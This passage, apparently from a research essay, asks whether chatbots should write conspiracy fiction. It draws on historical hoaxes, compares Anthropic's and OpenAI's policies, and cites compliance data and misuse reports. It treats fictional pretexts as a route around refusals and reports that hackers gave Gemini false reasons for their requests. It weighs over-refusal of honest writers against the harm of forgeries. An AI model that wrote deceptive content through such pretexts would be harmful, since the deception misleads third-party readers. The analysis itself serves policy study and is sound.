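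*Fiction Imitating History, or History Imitating Fiction?* (2011) quotes Eco's view that the *Protocols* fooled people because it was so convincing as a narrative. This is a little hard to reconcile with the text, which has so little plot that one Russian politician called it a monograph. The drama was mostly in the stories about how it had been obtained. Sergei Nilus, who reprinted it in 1905, said that a woman had stolen it from a leading Freemason in France, later that a friend had taken it from a Zionist headquarters, and later still that it came from a congress in Switzerland. These stories contradict one another, but each explains why nobody could produce the original.

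The *Protocols* didn't convince everybody. The journalist Mikhail Menshikov saw the document in 1902, before publication, and wrote that he didn't believe it. The London *Times* was less sure in May 1920, when it asked whether the document was a forgery and, if so, how it could have predicted so much.

In August 1921, *Times* correspondent Philip Graves showed that the *Protocols* copied large parts of Joly's book. A Russian émigré in Constantinople had given him a copy. The British journalist Lucien Wolf had pointed to *Biarritz* as another source in 1920. By 1921, readers had been seeing the copied material without its satirical frame for about eighteen years.

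Publishers kept printing the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* after it was exposed as a fabrication. The Nazi Party's publishing house had printed it 22 times by 1938, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's list of key dates. The carmaker Henry Ford, whose newspaper had run 91 articles based on the text, apologised in 1927 and told foreign publishers to stop printing the book version of the articles, but they ignored him. These figures show how keen some publishers were to circulate the text, but they don't measure how many readers believed it.

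### Readers who know that a text is invented

Some people used these texts knowing they were fictional or forged. The nineteenth-century French writer Gougenot des Mousseaux quoted Sidonia, a character in a novel by Benjamin Disraeli, as evidence of a Jewish conspiracy. Fink says that Gougenot des Mousseaux knew the source, and that conspiracy theorists could justify such use in two ways. They could argue that the plotters may have published their plan as fiction in advance so that nobody would believe a later exposure, or that the plotters may control publishing so tightly that an honest writer could reveal the truth only in a novel.

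If Ana reasoned like this, the word "novel" on the cover would give her no reason to doubt Dr Hale, and might even seem suspicious. She could dismiss almost any correction in the same way, as part of the conspiracy.

Joseph Goebbels, later the Nazi propaganda minister, went further in a 1924 diary entry that the US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes. He called the *Protocols* a forgery but professed to believe in its "intrinsic" truth. Showing him Joly's book would not have changed his mind, since he already accepted that the *Protocols* was forged.

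Restoring the fictional framing therefore helps only people who see it as a reason for doubt. Des Mousseaux and Goebbels were committed antisemites who had uses for the material, so their reactions are a poor guide to an ordinary reader's.

### *Report from Iron Mountain*

The creators of *Report from Iron Mountain* (1967), a satire, never labeled it as fiction. Victor Navasky and other editors of the satirical magazine *Monocle* got the idea from a news story that blamed a fall in share prices on a "peace scare". Leonard Lewin wrote the book as the leaked report of a secret government group studying what would happen if lasting peace broke out. The group decides that the United States might not survive it, so it looks for threats that could replace war, including hostile aliens and deliberately increased pollution.

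The Dial Press published *Report from Iron Mountain* as non-fiction. John Kenneth Galbraith, a famous economist who was in on the joke, reviewed it in *The Washington Post* under a false name and vouched for its authenticity. *U.S. News & World Report* claimed to have confirmation that the report was real, and quoted an unnamed official who said that President Johnson had "hit the roof" on reading it. Apart from the report's recommendations, readers had little to tell them that it was a joke, and its author, Leonard Lewin, had copied the style of real studies by the Rand Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military.

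In March 1972, more than four years after the book came out, Lewin admitted in *The New York Times Book Review* that he had written it. The chatbot experiments gave corrections directly to participants, but the book's readers had to come across Lewin's admission on their own. Someone who read the book in 1967 and missed that issue could easily have gone on believing it.

The book went out of print in 1980. In the early 1990s the far-right group Liberty Lobby and the Noontide Press published their own edition, describing it as a US government document. That description would also have helped them legally, because federal government works have no copyright in the United States, so they owed Lewin nothing if the report was genuine. Lewin sued for copyright infringement. The two sides settled in 1994, and Lewin received more than a thousand copies of the unauthorised edition.

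Copies also circulated among militia groups on the internet, and *JFK* quotes the report in one scene. A new edition in 1996 called it a satirical hoax, but some conspiracy theorists reject Lewin's confession and say the report is real. To label his work as fiction, Lewin published a confession, went to court and added an afterword, but these could not reach every copy already in circulation.

### *Alternative 3*

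*Alternative 3* originally had more signs that it was fiction. Anglia Television, a British company, made it as a mock documentary and planned to show it on 1 April 1977, when viewers would expect a hoax. The broadcast slipped to 20 June, which removed that cue without anybody trying to deceive viewers further.

The programme looked like an ordinary episode of a science series, and Tim Brinton, a real broadcaster, presented it. In the story, reporters investigate the disappearance of several scientists and discover a secret American and Soviet plan to settle Mars, because pollution will soon make the Earth uninhabitable. It ends with a decoded videotape of a landing on Mars in 1962. The closing credits name the actors, so viewers who switched off before the credits would have missed the clearest evidence that the story was invented.

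In 1978 Sphere Books published a tie-in book by Leslie Watkins and marketed it as non-fiction. The programme had featured an invented astronaut called Bob Grodin, but the book attributed made-up quotations to real astronauts, including Buzz Aldrin. It had no closing credits to show that it was fiction, and a reader who looked up Aldrin would have found that he really had walked on the moon.

Avon Books sold an American edition as non-fiction too, and in 2010 an anonymous editor released an unofficial "unexpurgated" version online. That label suggested that somebody had been hiding the real story, even though the programme's makers had openly admitted the hoax.

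The original deception was fairly mild, and the publishers probably wanted to sell books, but the effect on the fictional frame was much the same as that of political hostility with *Biarritz*. People who picked up the book in a shop were less likely to recognise the story as fiction than people who had watched the whole programme.

### What made these texts easy to pass off as fact

*Report from Iron Mountain* and *Alternative 3* already looked like a government study and a television documentary, so anyone who wanted to present them as fact had little to change. Fiction that doesn't look like a documentary can also be passed off as fact if someone rewrites it. *Biarritz* was a sensational novel and Joly's book was a dialogue between dead men, yet the *Protocols*, which reworked material from both, has reached more countries than either of the modern hoaxes.

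Real names and places help fiction pass as fact because readers can check them. Prague has an old Jewish cemetery, and the Rothschild bank in Goedsche's plot was real. Checking such details can make readers more confident in a story without giving them evidence about its central claim. Chatbots create the same problem when they mislead people with true statements.

Fiction is also easier to circulate as fact when a passage makes sense on its own. The conspirators in *Biarritz* explain their whole plan in one chapter, so a newspaper could print that chapter without summarizing the rest of the novel. A plot that readers piece together from clues over three hundred pages is much harder to excerpt.

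Someone also needs a motive to present the fiction as fact. Antisemites wanted evidence for what they already believed, Liberty Lobby wanted a book it didn't have to pay for, and Sphere presumably wanted sales. Motive may be the most important of these features, since a determined editor can add the other three, but these cases can't establish that because they include only fiction that was successfully passed off as fact.

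These cases show that people can pass off fiction as fact, but not how often it happens. Historians remember *Biarritz* because the deception worked, and hardly anybody records a forged speech that every newspaper turned down. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishers bring out 10,000 conspiracy novels, of which 2,000 contain a speech that makes sense on its own. People pass off three of the novels as fact, and all three contain such a speech. Looking only at those three would exaggerate the danger of such speeches, because the other 1,997 novels that contain one caused no trouble.

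Dr Hale's thriller lacks most of these features. It has chapters and a car chase, its main characters are invented, and anyone who searches for Dr Hale's name will find the novel. The exception is the lecture, which contains the whole accusation against the vaccine's manufacturer in a few pages. An editor could cut the reporter's questions, replace Dr Hale with a real scientist and call the result a leaked transcript, which is roughly what happened to the cemetery scene.

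All these cases involved human writers, and the rewriting took some skill. A chatbot could turn the chapter into a transcript in seconds, which matters when deciding whether to allow the chapter.

AI-written stories may also be harder to trace. Graves could expose the *Protocols* because some copies of Joly's book had escaped seizure by the French police, and the Prague speech could be traced to a novel that anyone could buy. If Carl never publishes the thriller and only the lecture circulates, there will be no book to compare it with. Ben could search for every sentence in the screenshot and find only other copies of the screenshot.

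## What AI companies' rules say about conspiracy stories

Whether Carl gets his thriller depends partly on which company's chatbot he asks. Anthropic's rules for users of its Claude models leave it unclear whether he may ask for it. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's guidance for its models is more permissive about fiction, and few of its exceptions would cover a story about a vaccine. Neither text allows every conspiracy story presented as fiction.

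### Rules for users and guidance for models

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products. Anthropic may warn people who break it, limit their access or close their accounts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instead describes how OpenAI wants its models to respond, and the company trains them to follow it. OpenAI has separate usage policies for its customers.

A model can therefore follow the rules and still write something that its user misuses. In OpenAI's example, a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. OpenAI admits that this isn't ideal, but it treats such cases as misuse by the user, not misbehaviour by the model, and may take action against the user's account.

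Anthropic says its automatic safeguards may also block a reply to someone who hasn't broken the policy. So neither a refusal nor a finished chapter proves whether Carl followed the rules.

Some people are out of reach of both texts. Whoever cropped Dr Hale's speech into Ben's screenshot may never have used a chatbot.

### Anthropic's clause on conspiratorial narratives

The disinformation section of Anthropic's policy bars users from creating, disseminating or amplifying conspiratorial narratives "meant to target a specific group, individual, or entity". A separate clause bans false or misleading information on medical, health or science issues. Another bans impersonating real people, or inventing fake ones, to mislead audiences about where something came from. The impersonation clause ends by allowing "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", and whether that exception also covers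 conspiracy stories depends on how the clauses fit together.

The allowance covers a comedian who writes a speech for a real politician and labels it as a joke. Anthropic didn't repeat it in the clause on conspiratorial narratives or the one on health. When a drafter puts an exception in one clause and leaves it out of the next, lawyers often infer that the omission is deliberate. If Anthropic's omission was deliberate, calling the thriller fiction wouldn't help Carl under either clause.

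But comparing Anthropic's rules can also support the view that its conspiracy clause doesn't cover fiction. Its child safety rules ban sexualising minors "including in fictional settings", and it would hardly need those words if its bans always covered fiction. The conspiracy clause neither exempts fiction nor explicitly includes it, so I don't think the wording settles whether fiction is covered.

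The words "meant to target" may matter more. Suppose Dr Hale accuses the vaccine's real manufacturer by name. A novelist might use a well-known company because the plot needs a believable villain, without wanting to harm it. Carl asked for a pamphlet first, which suggests he wants readers to believe the accusation. Both could produce the same chapter with the same label on the cover, but only Carl would clearly fall under the clause. If the company is invented, the clause probably doesn't apply, unless readers can easily tell which real company it stands for.

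The health clause doesn't mention purpose. Taken literally, it covers the tracker, the *Boston Legal* episode in which an EpiPen fails to save a child, and even Dr Hale's passing remark about storage temperature. Anthropic presumably doesn't want to ban every medical drama with a mistake in it, so the clause seems more likely to apply only to content that somebody presents as true.

But readers of the planted-fact stories picked up false information even though they knew they were reading fiction. If Anthropic wants to keep people from acquiring false beliefs about health, the narrower reading leaves out one way they acquire them.

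### What Anthropic changed after 2024

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June that year, had no allowance for fiction in any of these clauses. The company has since rewritten most of them:

| Subject | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section heading | Misinformation | Disinformation |
| Conspiratorial narratives | "Create and advance" | "Create, disseminate, or amplify" |
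| Health and science | "Provide" false information | "Create or disseminate" it |
| Impersonation | Banned without consent or legal right | No mention of consent, but an allowance for clearly disclosed fiction |

The change from "and" to "or" broadens the conspiracy clause. Under the 2024 wording, Carl could have argued that he had created the chapter on his laptop but not advanced it. The clause now covers creating it, if he means it to target somebody.

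The new heading, by contrast, suggests that the rules may not cover honest fiction. People usually use "misinformation" for any false claim and "disinformation" for one that somebody spreads in order to deceive, which an honest novelist doesn't do. But users have to follow the clauses under the heading, and relying on the heading to narrow them would be risky.

Anthropic evidently considered fiction when it revised this section, because it added the allowance to the impersonation clause. It may have decided not to give conspiracy stories the same protection, or it may have added the allowance only where the problem was obvious, since parody nearly always involves impersonating someone.

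The older policy also shows that "target" is ambiguous. One clause, which Anthropic has since dropped, banned creating and spreading misleading information in order to target specific people, meaning its audience. In the conspiracy clause, "target" more naturally refers to whoever the story accuses. If it can also refer to the audience, a thriller that Carl writes around one friend's worries would target an individual even if every company in it were invented.

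### OpenAI's instructions on creative writing

The Model Spec sorts its instructions by how easily people can override them. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root-level rule. A user can override a user-level default with an explicit instruction. Context alone can override a guideline, so if a user asks for a realistic pirate, for example, the model may swear without being told it can.

When a user asks for help with roleplay or creative work, the model should help without trying to impose an objective point of view. So Dr Hale can win the argument with the reporter, and the model shouldn't add a sceptic like Scully if Carl doesn't want one.

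OpenAI's rule against lying is a user-level default. The model shouldn't mislead users or third parties by making false statements or leaving out important facts. As an example of the rule's limits, OpenAI describes someone who wants made-up government statistics for a satirical news article. The model should supply them, and OpenAI comments, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". Elsewhere, it gives creative writing as an example of when the model should be willing to write untrue things.

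This test works well for the person making the request. Carl and Ana know that Dr Hale is invented, but Ben doesn't, and OpenAI's comment is about what the user expects, not what later readers expect. A fake unemployment figure attributed to a finance ministry is the sort of claim that people could repeat without the satire around it. The default mentions third parties, so a model might take Ben into account, but nothing in the satire example would lead it to.

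OpenAI relies mostly on its rules for customers to deal with how a generated text affects people who read it later. The Model Spec warns developers that using a model's output to mislead others may violate those rules. OpenAI says it can't easily prevent abuses such as spam and scams through the model's behaviour, because they depend on what people do with a text afterwards. Passing fiction off as fact is hard to prevent for the same reason.

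### Where fiction makes no difference

Some of OpenAI's root-level rules apply to fiction too. The ban on sexual content involving minors explicitly covers fiction. The model must also refuse to write a recruitment pamphlet for the Islamic State, even with a disclaimer.

Hateful content about a religious or ethnic group is allowed only in a critical, analytical or educational context that doesn't endorse it. Goedsche's cemetery scene would fail that test, even though it appeared in a novel. A historical novel that showed how antisemites turned the scene into a rabbi's speech might pass. By contrast, OpenAI's rules on gore and erotica make an explicit exception for artistic contexts.

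None of the listed reasons for refusing mentions conspiracy theories or false claims about health. The omission is probably deliberate. When OpenAI announced an earlier revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it wrote that it intended the list to cover all its reasons for wanting a model to refuse. The 2025 version describes the list as comprehensive for the time being. Models are also supposed to refuse only when an instruction requires it. Together, these passages favour writing the thriller.

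### Whether Carl needs a story at all

AI companies' rules may even favour writing a conspiracy pamphlet. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". By October 2025, the company's rules were much more permissive about persuasion that users request. If a user says taxes are bad and invites the model to change their mind, the model should argue for taxes. It should also argue that Stalin was a good leader if asked, though OpenAI's sample answer first mentions the millions of deaths.

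Those are opinions, but whether a vaccine contains a transmitter is a question of fact, and on factual questions the model should by default rely on evidence from reliable sources. OpenAI's closest example is a user who insists that the Earth is flat. The model should say that the scientific consensus is otherwise, without trying to persuade the user. OpenAI doesn't give an example of a user who asks for a flat-Earth pamphlet.

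Honesty and accuracy are user-level defaults, so Carl could argue that an explicit request for a false pamphlet overrides them. I think the text leaves this open. If he is right, the pamphlet is allowed even without a fictional frame. The frame only makes the request easier to grant, because no honesty rule has to be overridden when the user doesn't expect the truth.

OpenAI is much stricter about political persuasion aimed at particular people. A root-level rule bans content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person or demographic group, though the model may write a persuasive speech for a general audience. It may not, for example, write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. If a father describes himself and asks the model to change his view of a candidate, it should give him general arguments, because otherwise anyone could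 get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

OpenAI's rule has no exception for stories. If a user describes a friend's fears and asks for a thriller that will turn the friend against the government, the model should refuse. If the user only wants the friend to distrust a vaccine, whether the model should refuse depends on whether that distrust is a political view, and OpenAI doesn't define "political view."

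Carl's state of mind can also matter. Under another root-level rule, the model shouldn't affirm or escalate unfounded beliefs that might cause distress. OpenAI's examples involve users who think newsreaders can read their thoughts. If Carl seemed frightened that a vaccine was tracking him, a thriller in which Dr Hale proves him right could do the same harm as agreeing with him. The examples are ordinary conversations, though, so it isn't clear how the rule applies to a story.

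### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI has since reorganised its guidance. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

These values conflict over Carl's thriller. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected. Both give a model more reason to think about Ben than the satire example did. But faithfulness to human intent favours giving Carl what he asks for. In the same account, honesty means the model is truthful about what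 it knows, does and is unsure of, so writing a thriller need not violate it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI left its most basic prohibitions unchanged, and users can still explicitly override user-level defaults. The 2025 passages on fiction are therefore probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants, though some of the wording may have changed.

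Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help in difficult cases. A useful example for Carl's purposes would be a legal request, framed as fiction, where the user's intent and the foreseeable harm conflict.

### Five versions of the request

Small changes to what Carl asks for can change the answer. The table applies Anthropic's current rules for users and OpenAI's 2025 guidance for models, so its two columns answer different questions:

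| What Carl asks for | May he use Claude for it? | Should OpenAI's model write it? |
|---|---|---|
| A thriller about an invented vaccine and company | Almost certainly | Yes |
| A thriller accusing the real manufacturer | Unclear | Probably |
| The same thriller, tailored to a friend's fears | Unclear | Not if it targets the friend's political views |
| Dr Hale's lecture as a leaked transcript from a real scientist | No, unless clearly labelled as fiction | Unclear |
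| A pamphlet presented as true | No | Unclear |

OpenAI's usage policies still limit what Carl may do with the result, even if the last column reads "yes".

The transcript is the first example where Anthropic's allowance for fiction matters, because attributing the speech to a real scientist is impersonation. Anthropic requires clear disclosure but doesn't say how prominent it has to be. *Report from Iron Mountain* would clearly fail, but *Alternative 3* is a harder case because its disclosure came in the closing credits. Anthropic also doesn't say whether a label at the top of a document is enough if a reader can crop it off.

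OpenAI's model might treat the transcript as a formatting job, since under the Model Spec it should help users reformat and paraphrase text they supply, changing only what they ask it to. But a fake leak attributed to a real scientist has little purpose except to mislead third parties, which the model shouldn't do by default. The case for writing the transcript is much stronger if Carl asks for it as a prop in the novel.

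The order of Carl's requests could matter too. Anthropic bans users from intentionally bypassing its safeguards by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. If Carl asked for the thriller only after Claude refused to write the pamphlet, this might look like a bypass, but if the policy permits the thriller, he has replaced a forbidden request with an allowed one, as Anthropic would presumably want. The ban on bypassing safeguards doesn't determine whether the thriller is harmful.

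OpenAI tells its models to take earlier messages into account, and to refuse help when a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if they would give it in another context. But spreading a false story about a vaccine is legal in many places, so Carl's purpose may not count as illicit. When the purpose is unclear, the model should normally assume good intentions and shouldn't question the user to decide whether to refuse.

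### From written rules to actual replies

A model may not behave as its maker's guidance describes. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Model Spec that its released models didn't yet fully reflect the document. Models can also be stricter than the guidance. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to argue for conspiracy theories, it usually didn't, although OpenAI generally lets developers instruct a model to take one side.

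The usage policy is an even weaker guide to Claude's behaviour, because it describes what users may do. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their makers' published guidance, notes that Anthropic trains its models on a "constitution" of behavioural principles. Mowshowitz says this constitution is more concerned with character and virtue, while the Model Spec is more concerned with principles and rules of action. Guidance about character leaves more to the model's judgment, so two equally faithful readings could lead to different decisions about Carl's chapter.

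*SpecEval* uses some models to judge other models' replies, which works best when the guidance is clear. A judge could fairly mark OpenAI's model down for refusing to write the thriller about an invented vaccine. The Model Spec is less clear about the leaked transcript, so that score would partly reflect the judge's own interpretation of the spec.

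## Whether a creative-writing exception is a loophole for misuse

If a chatbot refuses to write Carl's pamphlet and then writes his thriller, he may seem to have found a way round the refusal. A critic of the creative-writing exception could argue as follows:

1. Models write as fiction some conspiracy content that they would refuse to argue for directly.
2. The fictional version is about as persuasive as the refused argument would have been.
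3. Knowing that a text is fiction doesn't protect readers, or somebody removes the fictional frame before they see it.
4. So the exception adds harm.

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that people who want to mislead can't easily get an equally good text some other way. If Carl could copy a pamphlet from a website in a minute, the thriller would add little harm, however persuasive it was.

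### Do models write as fiction what they refuse to argue?

No published experiment seems to have compared models' responses to requests for the same conspiracy theory as an argument and as a story. OpenAI's 2025 guidance suggests its models should write the story more readily, but models don't always follow their guidance. People sometimes get past refusals by giving a false reason for a request. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that hackers did this with Google's Gemini. Those hackers wanted technical help and didn't pretend to be writing fiction, so their success is weak evidence about conspiracy stories.

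Even without that experiment, compliance rates put a limit on how much the exception could add. If a model already grants a share *p* of direct requests, a fictional pretext that always worked could raise the total by at most 1 − *p*. These are the limits for the four models that Costello and colleagues told to argue for conspiracy theories:

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Most that a fictional pretext could add |
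|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 3 percentage points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 6 percentage points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 12 percentage points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 79 percentage points |

The exception therefore matters most for models that otherwise refuse. A company that makes its model stricter about arguments also gives people more reason to try stories. The gain would be smaller than the limit, because a model would presumably refuse some stories too. If half of the failed requests succeeded as fiction, the gain would be about 39 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

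A model might refuse more often without the researchers' explanation and their permission to lie. If Claude Opus 4.6 complied with only 60% of requests without these, for example, the limit would rise from 3 points to 40. Newer models may also be stricter.

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations and refused in 15.6%, and participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Under a creative-writing exception, someone who is unsure about a vaccine and asks for a thriller could therefore miss a fairly effective correction. A person trying to persuade others would probably ignore the correction and look for the text elsewhere.

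One place to look is another company's model. Suppose Carl tries GPT-5.2 first and goes to Claude Opus 4.6 whenever that fails. If the two models' decisions are independent, his chance of getting the argument is:

0.214 + 0.786 × 0.97 ≈ 0.976

A fictional pretext could then add little more than two percentage points. As long as one capable model argues for conspiracy theories on request, a stricter company's rules about fiction make little difference to a determined user. They would matter more if every major model became as strict as GPT-5.2, although some people could still run a model on their own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese influence campaign that appears to have run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen locally.

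### How much harm would the story do?

The rough estimate from the chatbot experiments was that a fictional version might raise belief by about three points, compared with 13.6 for a conversation. If that guess is right and every request GPT-5.2 refused had instead produced a thriller, belief would rise by an average of about 2.4 points across all requests. For Claude Opus 4.6, the average rise would be about 0.1 points.

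The fictional framing may stop Ana from believing the microscope scene but not the false storage temperature. It can't protect Ben because he never sees the framing.

Removing the fictional frame takes some work, though. Carl has to turn Dr Hale's lecture into a leaked transcript himself or ask a chatbot to do it. A model could write the thriller but refuse to produce the transcript, since the intention to deceive is easiest to see in that request. Carl could still spend ten minutes making the edits himself, but the AI would then have saved him less work than the critic suggests.

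Readers who come to believe a claim may not share it. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it rose by about nine percentage points, and after Gemini by about four. None of these increases was statistically significant, although all three models raised belief by at least 16 points.

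### What influence operations have asked for

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they detect, including influence operations, in which people secretly try to shape public opinion. If fiction were a popular loophole, these reports would be a natural place to find it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine such operations, and three OpenAI reports from the same year describe seven more. In none of the sixteen does anyone seem to have disguised a request for propaganda as a request for fiction.

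The operators mostly wanted text that would pass as fact. According to Anthropic, when Claude flagged claims as unverified in an operation linked to Russian state media, the operator told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. An operation in the Central African Republic produced forged government documents. An operator in Bangladesh used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to generate at least 300 false stories, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Like Dr Hale's, these stories were invented, but the operator meant them for videos that rural viewers would take as news.

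OpenAI describes an invented expert, Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. African news websites published articles under his name, some of which a user had generated with ChatGPT. Dr Hale plays a similar role in the thriller, but the news articles, unlike a novel, weren't labelled as fiction.

Some operators have asked for creative work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that people from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia used Gemini to produce political satire and propaganda, though Google hadn't found the results in circulation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts used to request comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The satire and comics were themselves the propaganda, and neither report suggests that the operators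 chose a creative form to avoid a refusal.

How much should the absence of fictional pretexts count? Suppose the sixteen operations were a random sample. If 17% of all operations used such a pretext, the chance of finding none in the sample would be:

(1 − 0.17)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

So even if the sample were random, about one operation in six could still have used fiction. It isn't random, since Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases. Investigators might also overlook a chapter of a thriller because it looks like the fiction that thousands of honest customers write. The reports also contain little about individuals like Carl, because the companies were mainly looking for organised operations.

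The reports are better evidence that getting the text is seldom the hard part. One user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. OpenAI thinks the number of followers explains the difference in views better than the use of AI does. Anthropic likewise found that most of the content it traced drew little or no real engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media.

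Refusing to help didn't necessarily stop an operation either. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model declined. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. The campaign seems to have achieved little, as none of its memes on the art site Pixiv got more than 108 views. So the refusal may still have made the campaign slower or worse, but one case isn't enough to tell.

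### The case for letting models write conspiracy fiction

Powerful people do sometimes plot in secret, and stories are one way the public thinks about it. *The Rainmaker*, *Wag the Dog* and Maurice Joly's satire on Napoleon III all use such plots to criticise the powerful. A model that refused to write any plot of this kind would refuse some of the fiction that does most to encourage an often healthy suspicion of those in power.

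The critic can rightly reply that some of these stories don't need a real vaccine. But satire often needs a recognisable target, and a novelist may want to show how a false rumour about a real vaccine takes hold in a town. The rumour in that novel has to be convincing, even if the plot later disproves it.

People also don't need AI to write conspiracy theories. Goedsche wrote one in 1868, and anyone can find an anti-vaccine pamphlet online today. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed research institute whose website looked impressive mostly because of copied work. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, and OpenAI's models had written none of the articles on the site. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the articles.

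AI makes it easier to produce text in volume, translate it and tailor it to a reader. A French advertising agency described in Anthropic's report published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on its fake news sites. This weakens the claim that AI adds nothing, but it is more an argument against mass production than against a single thriller. Tailoring is the bigger worry for fiction, because Carl can't go to a website and copy a novel about his friend's particular fears.

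Refusals also affect people who don't want to mislead anyone. Nobody seems to have measured how often models refuse honest thriller writers, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot for a thriller about a vaccine conspiracy, 100 of them want to pass it off as fact, and the company refuses all 10,000 requests. If 80 of the 100 get their text elsewhere, the refusals stop 20 people and inconvenience 9,900 honest ones, or 495 for each person stopped. If honest writers find another source just as often, 1,980 of them go without, or 99 for each person stopped.

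Those ratios don't settle the question, because the harms aren't equal. An honest writer who gets a refusal loses some time, or perhaps a chapter, but a successful forgery can do damage for decades, as the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* did. A company could accept 99 unnecessary refusals to prevent a forgery that harmful, but would find them much harder to justify if they only prevented a chapter that 57 people see.

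The calculation also assumes that the model can't tell the two groups apart. Carl's request for a thriller may be word for word the same as a novelist's, so the model or the company needs to look at something other than the wording to separate them. Google Threat Intelligence Group makes a similar point about the hackers, whose requests would have been harmless if their explanations had been true.

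### Three ways to handle the request

A company could trust the label and write anything that the user calls fiction. It could refuse the theme, so that its models never write about vaccine conspiracies. Or it could judge the text by features that make fiction easier to misuse. The historical cases suggest real targets, a documentary form and passages that make sense on their own, to which a company could add fabricated evidence and plans for distribution. Each rule makes mistakes when it is the only one:

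| Rule | What it would wrongly allow | What it would wrongly block |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the label | A fake transcript headed "fiction", which Carl can crop | Almost nothing |
| Refuse the theme | A medical romance that gives a dangerous storage temperature | An honest thriller about an invented vaccine |
| Refuse real targets | A lecture claiming that vaccines in general hide trackers | A satire about a real drug company |
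| Refuse fabricated evidence | A lecture that misleads with true facts | Dr Hale's microscope scene, and most detective stories |
| Refuse documentary form | An ordinary scene that Carl later rewrites as a transcript | A novel told through letters and leaked files |
| Refuse passages that stand alone | A false conclusion that readers piece together from clues | A courtroom speech or a villain's confession |
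| Refuse planned deception | A thriller for a user who keeps such plans quiet | A novel whose plot includes a plan to spread a forgery |

Trusting the label is the easiest rule for users to predict, and it barely burdens honest writers. But it makes the decision depend on a word that Carl can easily type. Refusing the theme avoids that problem but creates a worse one for writers, because it treats a novel about the damage done by a vaccine rumour the same as a forgery.

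The model can judge the text better if it weighs the features together, since honest fiction often has one or two of them. The thriller about an invented company has fabricated evidence and a lecture that makes sense on its own, but few other worrying features. If Carl asks for the lecture as a leaked transcript in which a real scientist accuses the real manufacturer, it also has real targets and a documentary form. If he adds that he plans to post it as genuine, the model no longer has a good reason to write it.

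A model that weighed these features would probably refuse to write *Report from Iron Mountain*, because the satire posed as a secret government study. Somebody who values hoaxes as satire would count that as a loss, while somebody who remembers militia groups passing it around might not. The approach is also less predictable than the other two, because models may weigh the same features differently, so two writers could get different answers to similar requests.

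A user's distribution plans are the best evidence of intent, but a model writing one chapter will rarely have access to them. The company may see more by reviewing activity across the account. Anthropic says it can sometimes detect an operation at the planning stage, before anything appears on social media, and OpenAI (2025) says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. Anthropic already bans distributing any content through networks of fake outlets, and a rule like that can apply to a thriller without the model having to infer why someone wants it.

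A model can also write the chapter so that the fictional frame is harder to remove. The reporter could interrupt Dr Hale every few lines, and each part of the lecture could mention the invented company by name. A screenshot would still contain signs that it came from a story, and Ben could look up the company and find that it doesn't exist. Carl could edit these details out, but that would take more work, and a model could refuse to do it for him. No experiment seems to have tested whether such details help readers.

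### What a truth constraint could mean in a story

A truth constraint can't cover every sentence of a thriller, so a workable version would have to distinguish plot events from the real-world facts in the story.

The model could keep a story's background facts accurate. Dr Hale could find an invented transmitter in an invented vaccine, but the storage temperatures, regulators and size of pet chips would be real. This would avoid the kind of error that readers most readily pick up from fiction. The model would have to make an exception for characters who are supposed to be wrong, such as a quack whose advice the plot shows to be bad, and work out which characters those are.

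The rule could also cover real people and organisations, so that the model would write about a villainous fictional drug company but wouldn't invent crimes for a real one. This would block some satire, unless the joke was too exaggerated to be taken as an accusation. A rule limited to named companies would also miss claims that name no company, such as the one that all vaccines contain trackers.

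Neither version would stop a story from misleading people with true facts. The models in the latest chatbot experiment differed greatly in how often they made false claims when arguing for a theory:

| Model | False claims | Average rise in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | 20.9 points |
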